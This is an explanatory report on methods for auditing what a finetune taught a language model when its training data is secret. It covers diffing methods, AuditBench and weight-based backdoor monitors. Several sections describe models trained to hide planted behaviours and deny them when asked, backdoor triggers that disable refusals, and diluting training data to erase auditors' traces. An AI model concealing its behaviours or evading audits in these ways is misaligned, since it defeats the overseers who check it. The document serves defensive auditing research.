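# Verifying what a finetune taught a model without its training data

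## What a finetune changes and what can be asked about it

Finetuning means further training an existing machine-learning model, called the base model, on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Developers use it to turn a general language model into, say, a legal assistant or a coding tool. The word finetune refers to both the extra training and the resulting model. Many developers publish or sell a finetuned model but keep its training data private. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as open weights without open data.

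Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, it finds a finetune with good test scores and one line about the training data, but no copy of the data. Before deploying the model, the company wants to know whether the training added any behaviour that the description leaves out. It may also worry that the trainer used copyrighted books, or doubt the page's statement that the model contains no knowledge of dangerous chemistry.

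This position is common. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 7.1% listed a training dataset in their metadata, and 29.6% named a base model. An empty field does not prove secrecy, since an owner may describe the data elsewhere or never fill in the form. But Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The base model's training data is often secret too. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies disclose, eight companies scored zero on all five indicators for training data.

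### How training moves the weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The computation depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights, most of them arranged in large matrices. Training changes these numbers in small steps. At each step the training program feeds the model a batch of examples and measures the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct next tokens. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

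θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. For example, Morris and colleagues ran their experimental finetunes for three passes through 10,000 examples. They used a step size of 0.0001 with Adam, a common refinement of the rule above that adapts the step for each weight. At 32 examples per step, such a run takes about 940 steps.

The weight difference is θ_f − θ₀, where θ₀ is the base model's weights and θ_f is the finetuned model's. It is the sum of all the training updates, so every example that changed the weights contributes to it. But these contributions are added together, and each update also depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, so nobody can simply read the examples back out. Morris and colleagues point out that a model easily has the capacity to memorise a finetuning dataset, since a trillion parameters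 fill about two terabytes and the dataset may take up less than one gigabyte.

The difference also includes changes that the trainer never intended. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that when Thomson Reuters, the information company, began with fairly simple finetuning, its models improved on the target tasks but got worse at other things. So even a correct description of the training data would not fully describe the finetuned model.

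Many finetunes do not touch the base weights at all. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original matrix W₀ and training a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the trainer picks, and α sets the strength of the addition. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like its base. The trained matrices A and B together form a LoRA adapter. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide and a rank of 8. Full finetuning adjusts all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers in that matrix, while the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each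 finetune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

An adapter published as a separate file gives an auditor the weight difference already isolated and confined to a few directions in each matrix. An undated count on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, attributes 134,553 derived models to Alibaba's Qwen family, and 94,320 of those are adapters. But a trainer can instead add BA into W₀ and release only the sum. The result looks like any other full set of weights, and an outsider needs the base model to recover the difference by subtraction.

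A model also computes activations and logits as it runs. Activations are the vectors of internal values at each layer for each token. Logits are the final scores, one for each possible next token, that are converted into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a finetune raises the last logit from 0 to 1, that token's probability rises from 9% to 21%. Someone who can read both models' logits can see this shift immediately, but someone with only their text output would need well over a hundred samples from each model to be reasonably sure of it.

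### Four claims

The company's worries correspond to four claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

- *The finetune taught the model X*, where X is a fact, a skill or a behaviour. This is a claim about a change, so it needs a comparison. If the base model already gave the same answers, the finetune did not introduce them.
- *The trainer used this text.* Here the object is a particular document or collection. A model can reproduce the plot of a novel because the trainer used reviews of it, and it can have trained on the novel and show little sign of that.
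- *The finetune did not teach X*, or a later procedure removed it. Developers make this claim about dangerous knowledge and hidden behaviours.
- *The trainer used only the declared data.* This concerns the whole training run, and one undeclared example is enough to make it false.

A claim that X is absent is the hardest of these to support. One clear example can establish that X is present. If the model writes out a forbidden recipe, it contains the recipe, whatever earlier tests found. Failed attempts to elicit the recipe can't establish that it is absent, however many there are, because the next prompt might succeed. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token messages.

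Random testing can limit how common a behaviour is likely to be. If 3,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no instance of it, we can say with 95% confidence that it appears on fewer than about one in a thousand prompts of that kind (the general rule is three divided by the number of tests). This may be all a buyer needs for a harmless quirk. It helps little if the trainer tied the behaviour to a secret phrase, because ordinary prompts will almost never contain that phrase.

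Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) built finetunes of this sort in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. Each one brought up a hidden topic, such as American basketball, only when the user's message began with a code whose first three digits were correct. The researchers asked each model 20 ordinary questions and had a second model guess the topic from the answers. The guesses averaged 1.38 on a five-point scale. When the researchers added the code before the same questions, the models mostly revealed the topic. A tester without the code would have wrongly concluded that these models had no hidden behaviour.

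The claim that the trainer used only the declared data is also a negative, but a training run has a finite list of examples and steps, whereas the prompts on which a model might reveal X cannot be listed in full. Someone with complete and accurate records could check the whole run. However, those records belong to the trainer, who is also the one making the claim. A cooperative trainer can partly address this problem with cryptographic proofs that keep the data secret.

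### Who can examine what

The literature usually classifies access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and read outputs, grey-box access as a partial view of the inner workings, and white-box access as access to weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to finetune. It treats information about how the developer built the system separately, as outside-the-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) instead counts the training data as part of white-box access. This difference matters a great deal when the finetuning data is secret, so it is safer to state exactly what the investigator has access to.

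| What the investigator has | What it adds | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Replies to chosen prompts | Customers of a hosted model, outside regulators |
| Logits | The exact probability of any next token | Outside evaluators with a special agreement |
| Finetuned weights | Activations, gradients, further training | The owner, and anyone who downloads an open model |
| Base and finetuned weights | The weight difference, and a comparison of activations on the same text | The trainer, and downloaders if the base is open and known |
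| The trainer's cooperation | Data, code and logs, or proofs about them | The trainer's own staff, and outsiders by contract or legal order |

Each of the first four rows includes the access in the rows above it, because anyone who can run the weights can also read the logits and the text. Cooperation is separate, because a trainer may show an auditor the dataset but withhold the model, or do the reverse. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor with white-box access can typically see the weights but not the training data.

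Outside evaluators of the most advanced commercial models tend to have the kinds of access listed near the top of the table. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often limit these evaluators to text output, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and that for some releases they had a week or less for testing. Logits would let evaluators estimate how often a behaviour occurs without drawing large samples. But developers have a reason to withhold logits, since outsiders can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

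Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the differences with an invented incident. A financial advice firm deploys another company's model, and after some weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. A poisoned finetuning set is one of several possible causes. The firm can review its logs and prompts and replay the conversations, but it cannot look inside the model. A regulator who sees only the harmful replies has to infer the cause from behaviour, which makes the conclusion much less certain. Only the model's provider can test directly whether the finetuning data caused the change, and the provider also has the most to lose from the answer.

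The company that downloads an open model is in a better position than that regulator because it has the finetuned weights and can run any experiment on them. To compute the weight difference, it also needs the base model, which the owner may not name. In March 2026 the coding-tool maker Cursor released a model without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this became public only after Kimi employees examined the model.

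### Measuring how often a test is wrong

Every method for checking one of the four claims makes mistakes, and researchers report them with a few standard measures. The clearest case is a membership test, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. It gives each text a score, and the tester flags every text above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC, short for area under the curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text that was not in the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

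The table shows two made-up tests on the same ten texts, five used (U) and five not used (N), ordered from highest to lowest score.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the texts | N U U U U U N N N N | U U U U N N N N N U |
| AUC (used text scores higher) | 20 of 25 pairs = 0.80 | 20 of 25 pairs = 0.80 |
| True positive rate with no false positives | 0 of 5 = 0% | 4 of 5 = 80% |
| True positive rate at a 20% false positive rate | 5 of 5 = 100% | 4 of 5 = 80% |

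The AUC is the same, but nobody could use test A to accuse a trainer, because its most confident flag is wrong. Real tests can differ in this way too. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two membership tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and both have an AUC of about 0.81. At a very low false positive rate, one catches 2.76% of the training images and the other catches far fewer. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for reporting results at low false positive rates, such as 0.1%, and showed that a simple test based on the model's loss catches nothing at those rates. Many earlier results had false positive rates between 3% and 40%, which the paper described as too high to mean much in practice.

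True and false positive rates also apply to a search for hidden behaviours, where a false positive is a report of something the trainer never put in. A claim that a behaviour is present depends more on a low false positive rate, while a claim that it is absent depends more on a high true positive rate. If a test catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a flag is 80 times as likely when the behaviour is present as when it is absent, but a clean result is only about five times as likely when the behaviour is absent as when it is present. How strongly a flag supports an accusation also depends on how common real cases are among everything tested, which *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) finds is often overlooked.

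## Reading a narrow finetune: models taught false facts about baking

To find out how well an auditing method works, researchers need models whose training they already know. They teach test models a chosen fact, behaviour or trait through finetuning, then score the auditor's conclusions against what they taught. One test model learned to give bad advice about baking cakes.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, trained this model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Another language model wrote the documents, which present false advice as professional technique. The advice is to preheat the oven to 450°F, use butter straight from the freezer, add a quarter cup of vanilla extract, pour boiling water into the finished batter and put the hot cake directly into the freezer. The researchers made versions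 of the model from several base models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

An auditor who asked for a cake recipe would soon notice something odd, but without the training data, they would have no reason to ask about cakes in particular. Three recent methods let the auditor look for the topic without guessing it first. All three are forms of model diffing, which compares a finetuned model with its base model to find what changed.

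### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. The auditor runs both models on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and records their activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage. For each position j from 1 to 5, the auditor then computes

δⱼ = average over all passages of (h_ft,j − h_base,j)

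where h_ft,j and h_base,j are the activations of the finetuned model and the base model at that position. Each passage affects the difference in its own way, and averaging over 10,000 of them cancels most of this variation. What remains is a shift that the finetuned model makes whatever it is reading.

The result is five long lists of numbers, which nobody can read directly. The auditor can turn them into words with a technique called Patchscope. The finetuned model gets a prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. While the model processes the question mark, the auditor replaces the activation at that position with a scaled copy of δⱼ. The model then tends to continue the pattern with tokens that match the inserted vector. The example words can affect the outcome, so Minder and colleagues used three sets and kept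 only the tokens that ranked high with all three.

For a version of the cake model with 1 billion parameters, the most likely token was "Culinary", at 52%. The Korean word for "you" was next at 40%, followed by "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" at much lower probabilities.

The auditor can also exaggerate the shift by adding δⱼ to the finetuned model's activations at every token while it writes, which is called steering. A larger addition has a stronger effect but eventually produces nonsense, so the researchers searched for the largest scale at which at least eight of ten outputs were still coherent. When they asked the steered cake model for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a "Cake Baking Method" involving hot vanilla.

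These examples may have been lucky, and a researcher who knows the answer may read too much into a list of tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 act as the auditor, using the tokens and steered texts, and had another model grade its written conclusion from 1 to 5. They tested 33 models: twenty had learned false facts (five sets of facts, each taught to four base models), six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats. For a grade of 2, the conclusion had to identify roughly the right topic. For a 4 on the false-fact models, it had to state about a quarter of the taught facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly.

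| What GPT-5 had to work with | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and up to 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat alone, up to 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences clearly helped, but mostly in identifying the topic. For the 1-billion-parameter cake model above, GPT-5 concluded that the training concerned technical culinary instruction, an answer that scored 3. Knowing the topic would still be very useful to an auditor, who could then ask both models how hot the oven should be. If the finetuned model answers 450°F and the base model answers 350°F, the auditor has direct evidence of what the finetune taught and no longer has to rely on an interpretation of the activation differences.

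The figures in the table are true positive rates. All 33 models had a topic to find, so the experiment does not show how often GPT-5 would report a topic for a finetune that had none. The 30% share of grades at 4 or above is also rather unstable. It rose to 60% when the researchers repeated the test once with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model.

ADL does not depend much on which base model the auditor has. Most developers train a model on general text and then tune it for chat. Minder and colleagues made the cake finetune from the chat version. They repeated the comparison using the model from before the chat tuning, for five sets of false facts and two model families, and found no significant difference in the grades. The traces also appear without a LoRA adapter, and were slightly stronger when all the weights were finetuned.

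### Counting the tokens whose logits rise

Minder and colleagues also tried other layers and found that the tokens became more relevant towards the end of the network, most of all in the last layer. That suggests comparing the logits themselves, as Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do. For a token v and a context x, meaning the text so far, they compute

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ_ft,v(x) − ℓ_base,v(x)

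where ℓ_ft,v and ℓ_base,v are the logits that the two models give to v. They recommend using 1,000 web texts and the first 30 positions of each, which makes 30,000 contexts. In each context the auditor selects the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most. The auditor then counts how many times each token was among those 100 and lists the most frequent ones. Kocher and colleagues call this top-K aggregation, with K = 100 here.

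For the cake model, "Technique" was among the selected tokens in 20.1% of contexts, "Precision" in 12.2% and "Frozen" in 9.6%. By comparison, a token picked at random would be among the top 100 in no more than about 0.1% of contexts, because a vocabulary usually has at least 100,000 tokens. "Frozen" also points to one of the false facts, the advice about frozen butter, not just to the general topic.

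The method can detect changes that would rarely show up in the model's writing. Suppose a finetune raises the probability of "cake" after a sentence about football from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The model will still almost never write "cake" there, but the logit has risen by about 4.6. If this happens in thousands of unrelated contexts, the increase will be visible in the count.

A single list is harder to interpret when the finetune covered several subjects. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way of finding topics in collections of documents. They build a matrix M with one row for each context and one column for each token. Each entry is the rise in that token's logit, or zero if the token was not among the top K. They then look for two much smaller matrices, W and H, such that

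M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, given as a weight for every token, and each row of W shows how strongly each topic appears in one context. Neither matrix can have negative entries, so topics can't cancel each other out. As a result, tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts end up in the same topic.

The researchers tried this on a model that had learned the false baking facts together with false facts about comments in computer code. They asked for five topics. One contained "Cake", "culinary" and the Chinese word for baking. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", with one stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters, which came from the training documents' headings. An auditor would have to work out that the third topic reflected the data's format, not its subject, and choose the number of topics without knowing how many there were.

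Diff Mining requires both models' logits for the whole vocabulary, but not access to their weights or activations. The two models must also tokenize text the same way. In practice, these requirements usually limit the method to downloaded finetunes with a known base.

### Writing text from the difference between two models

Both methods so far mainly produce clues about the topic. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) try to recover the taught facts themselves. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), also needs only logits.

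The auditor first removes the chat format, the special markers that normally signal a reply to a user. Without them, the model continues whatever text it receives. The auditor then gives it one of five openings that suggest no subject: an empty string, "The", "In", "A" or "It". Almost anything could follow these, so the base model gives no continuation a high probability, and the finetune can be the main influence on what the model writes.

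At each step, the auditor chooses the next token t according to a score that combines both models' probabilities:

score(t) = (1 + β) log p_ft(t) − β log p_base(t)

With β = 0, this is ordinary sampling from the finetuned model. With β = 1, the default, the chance of choosing a token is proportional to p_ft²/p_base, so tokens the finetune made more likely get a further boost. Suppose that after "Preheat the oven to", the base model gives 60% to 350 and 3% to 450, while the finetuned model gives 50% to 350 and 30% to 450. The finetuned model alone would still choose 350 more often. With β = 1, the values are 0.5²/0.6 ≈ 0.42 for 350 and 0.3²/0.03 = 3 for 450, so 450 is about seven times as likely as 350.

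The formula can also give nonsense tokens high values. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand in the finetuned model and one in a trillion in the base model would get a value of 10,000. CDD therefore considers only tokens whose probability in the finetuned model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's.

Brzozowski and colleagues generated ten texts from each opening, had a language model summarise the 50 texts, and had the summary graded three times. They tested all 20 combinations of the five sets of false facts and four base models. Their grading scale is stricter than the one Minder and colleagues used, so the grades in the two papers aren't comparable. A summary with only general vocabulary such as "baking techniques" gets at most a 2, and a 4 requires two to four exact names, numbers or mechanisms.

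CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 combinations. ADL, graded on the same scale, averaged 2.42 overall. The cake facts were the hardest set because they depend on exact temperatures and quantities. CDD averaged at least 4 on them for the three smaller models, but both methods failed on the 32-billion-parameter model. CDD took 17 seconds on average for the smaller models, compared with about 48 minutes for ADL.

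With β = 2 and no minimum probability, the largest model's average over the five sets of facts rose from 3.49 to 4.36. However, Brzozowski and colleagues could tell that these settings were better only because they knew the right answers, which an auditor with an undocumented model would not know.

Part of CDD's success comes from how it samples text, rather than from comparing two models. With β = 0 and no minimum probability, the auditor only samples text from the finetuned model, without the chat format and from vague openings. This scored 2.84 on a 1-billion-parameter model and 3.13 on the 32-billion-parameter one, while ADL averaged 2.4 and 2.1 on the same models. So someone without access to logits could still learn quite a lot from text alone, as long as the service lets them send text without the chat format. These scores also suggest that the chat format partly explains the weak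 results for chat alone in the table above.

A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the recovered text on baking, drug approval, software, politics and Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across these subjects. For four of the five sets of facts, she appeared in between 25% and 56% of the training documents, and her rate in the recovered text ranged from about a third of that to the same rate. For the cake facts, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the recovered text. An auditor who treated that text as a sample of the training data would overestimate how often she appeared in the cake documents by a factor of about 100.

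The same caution applies to the facts, because the grader had a list of the false baking tips and could pick out the ones that matched. An auditor without that list would see 50 texts that mix taught facts with details the model made up, and would need to check each claim against the base model or some other source.

CDD also worked on finetunes that weren't built as auditing tests. Brzozowski and colleagues trained a small Llama model separately on each of four existing datasets of causal and temporal reasoning questions. CDD scored 5 on all four, and ADL scored 1 or 2. When they trained one model on all four datasets together, CDD scored 4. CDD did worse on some versions whose training answers included written-out reasoning, because it recovered the questions but not the reasoning.

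### Why the traces exist, and how to dilute them

Oddly, training a model on documents about cakes also changes its activations on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. Every training document was about cakes, so the model could lower its loss by always favouring cake-related content, and there was no text on other subjects to penalise it for this.

They tested this by removing the shift. If P is the projection onto the direction of δ, they replaced each activation of the finetuned model with

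P h_base + (I − P) h_ft

where I is the identity matrix. This restores the base model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else as the finetune made it. If the explanation is right, the change should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

The researchers ran the test on three model families, each taught three of the sets of false facts. The loss on the training documents rose in all three families, much more than when they replaced other directions for comparison. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as the researchers had expected. In the Gemma model it rose slightly, by about as much as it did for the comparison directions, so we can't conclude much from that result.

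The explanation implies that including other subjects in the training data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added varying amounts of general web text. Adding 4,000 web texts, a ratio of 1 to 0.1, reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, none of the auditing agents averaged a grade above 2. The models still learned the false facts, but less firmly. This weakening was largest for Llama, whose trace had already disappeared at 1 to 0.1, and much smaller for Qwen and Gemma.

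This is a serious weakness for an auditor. Adding general text is easy, and a developer may do it just to keep the model from losing its other skills, but someone could also do it to hide the subject of a finetune. Dilution does not always hide the subject, though. When the researchers mixed ordinary chat data into the training of the harmful-advice models, GPT-5 still got better grades with ADL than with 50 chat prompts.

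Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on versions of the cake model with ratios from 1:0 (no added text) to 1:2. At every ratio, it produced more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better grades for the auditing agent. But they used only one base model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and compared Diff Mining only with a version of ADL that decodes δ by a simpler technique than Patchscope. Minder and colleagues had already found that technique weaker, so Diff Mining's advantage over the full ADL method may be smaller. There is less evidence on CDD because its scores on the false facts come from the original models, without any added text.

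Dilution can also create false leads. As Kocher and colleagues added more web text, pornographic terms often appeared in the list of boosted tokens. They suggest that the web text contained such language and that chat tuning had suppressed it. An auditor who knew nothing about the training might well conclude that someone had tuned the model on pornography.

### Broader finetunes

Commercial finetunes often use much more varied data than 40,000 documents about cakes. Chat tuning, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, uses examples on a huge range of subjects. Minder and colleagues applied ADL to three models before and after chat tuning and found no clear trace. The one apparent exception was at one position in a Qwen model, where the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant. These were phrases such as "under the condition" and "on the basis of". Nobody could check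 whether they were common in the training data, because the developer has not released it.

They also examined three finetunes that fall in between. Other researchers had made these from a model that accepts images, adapting it to biomedical pictures, food photographs and satellite photographs. The traces were almost absent, although GPT-5 could still describe the training in some cases. Its conclusions got worse when it could send the models five prompts, because it tended to describe imaginary pictures and ask about them. A very simple prompt that the researchers tried by hand often worked better than that. When they wrote "Tell me about this image" without attaching one, the base model usually refused, while the finetuned model often described the kind of picture it had trained on.

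Diff Mining has picked up at least one trace of a broader finetune. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model finetuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which reflect the style of the training data but don't show which problems the reasoning was about.

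## Finding behaviours a finetune was trained to hide

The cake model wasn't trained to hide what it had learned, so an auditor who suspected that it had learned about baking could find out by asking it about oven temperature. But a trainer who wants to keep a behaviour secret can add a second round of finetuning that teaches the model to deny it. To measure how well auditing works on such models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them for *AuditBench* and had an automated auditor investigate each one.

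### How AuditBench works

All 56 models start from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

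The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of suppressing confessions. Half the models learned from 3,000 transcripts in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving this way, much as the cake model learned from documents about baking.

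After this first stage, many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore had another language model try to extract confessions, and rewrote the replies that contained one to remove it. They used ordinary supervised finetuning to train some of the models on the rewritten replies and more examples of the behaviour. They trained the rest with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains the model away from the original confessions. The KTO models confessed less often.

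The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model and sometimes has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second language model checks them against the real one. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues audited every model 16 times with each tool.

This scoring is generous. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours and named ten of them at random would succeed in 71% of audits without sending a message. The real agent doesn't have the list, but flattery and self-promotion are obvious guesses for any chatbot, and the success rates include lucky matches. The scoring also doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An audit with one right answer and nine wrong ones counts as a full success, although a developer who received that report would have trouble knowing which of the ten to believe.

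Like the tests of the Activation Difference Lens, AuditBench includes only models with a planted behaviour, so it gives no false positive rate. The agent has to make ten guesses regardless of what it finds.

### What an auditor can find without opening the model

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
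| Sampling the user's side of the conversation, with automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work on text alone. Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text, which Brzozowski and colleagues also found revealing. The second tool gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write the user's message. This worked very well on the model that favours Anthropic researchers, which produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried claiming different employers and noticed the difference in treatment. With supervised suppression, the agent using this tool identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document version and 14 of 16 of the transcript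 version, but it rarely did so with chat alone.

These tools helped only when a second model wrote the prompts, 20 or 100 at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, success rates were 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with chat. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest that it may narrow as agents become more capable.

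Success rates also differed greatly between the two kinds of training, which the overall rates don't show. Text completion with automatic prompts succeeded in over 80% of audits of the document models. On the transcript models the gains were modest, and with KTO they largely disappeared. In that hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour was trained can't tell which success rate applies.

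Tools that look inside the model raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% for the document models with supervised suppression, but lowered it by more than three points for the KTO models. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because the steered models often generated false admissions of faults, which wasted the agent's time.

One of the better internal tools was the activation oracle, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed from earlier work. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor runs the suspect model on some text, copies its activations and inserts them into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the copied one, the oracle continues with

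h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The scaling means that the inserted vector is always as long as the one already there. The auditor can then ask a question in ordinary language, such as what secret word the model is keeping.

Patchscope, the technique that turned the baking traces into words, also inserts activations into a prompt, but without special training. An oracle trains on about a million examples, learning to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. None of the activations it trains on come from a finetuned model, so it has to generalise to the changes a finetune makes.

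Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. The finetuning data for these models was 90% ordinary chat, so the result did not depend on the undiluted training that made the cake model easy to read. But the oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often gives an answer when it has little evidence.

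### The strongest directions in the weight difference

An auditor who also has the base model can ignore the conversation and examine the weight difference. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, splits the change ΔW in any weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction, vᵢ, in the matrix's input and adds a vector along one direction, uᵢ, to its output. The number σᵢ is the piece's strength, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

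*Rank truncation* keeps only the first piece of each matrix, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The auditor adds this piece to the base weights and questions the resulting model. The method relies on the behaviour being the largest change the finetune made. If the effect of training against confessions is mostly in the weaker pieces, the truncated model will have the behaviour but will no longer deny it. There is no general reason to expect training to separate the two this way.

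*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that truncation beat the earlier methods by a wide margin on AuditBench's models trained on documents, but barely improved on the baseline for those trained on transcripts. One likely reason is that the documents describe the behaviour in words, so a model trained on them can repeat the description once nothing stops it from doing so, whereas a model trained on transcripts has only seen examples of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that the models trained on documents confessed more readily, even after being trained not to.

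The same abstract describes a second method, adversarial decoding. Like Contrastive Decoding Diffing, it exaggerates the difference between two models' logits while generating text. It matched the results of truncation and also worked without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the comparison. This would help an auditor who has a finetune of unknown origin.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the singular vectors to monitor a model during use. The monitor takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. For each direction, it records the cosine similarity with the model's activations (a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two vectors line up) and tracks the highest and lowest values so far. If a new input produces a value outside this range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range.

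The method needs no examples of the hidden behaviour, and its false positive rate is easy to bound. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false positive is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs.

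Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, where a secret trigger in the prompt switched off the model's refusal to help with harmful requests. Across nine set-ups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the inputs that contained a trigger, with false positives below 1%. This is a much better result than any on AuditBench, but the task was different, because the monitor only had to recognise the trigger when somebody used it. A company deciding whether to deploy the model would learn nothing about the backdoor from the monitor until an attacker sent the trigger.

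The directions can also give clues about a model's training before it is deployed. In three widely used chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions linked to mathematical problem solving, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The developer of one of the three, OLMo, had published its finetuning data, so the researchers could confirm that the data contained relevant material. These were broad finetunes, on which the Activation Difference Lens had found almost nothing. But finding that a model was trained to write image prompts does not rule out other hidden behaviours.

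### Training an adapter that makes a finetune describe itself

The methods above leave the auditor to interpret their output. Goel and colleagues, who built the models that mention a hidden topic only when given the right code, proposed Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which trains a model to give the interpretation itself.

1. The researchers choose a topic, such as basketball, and write down the correct answer to the question "What topic were you trained on?"
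2. They finetune the base model on that topic, and repeat this for thousands of other topics. Each finetune is a small LoRA adapter with a known label.
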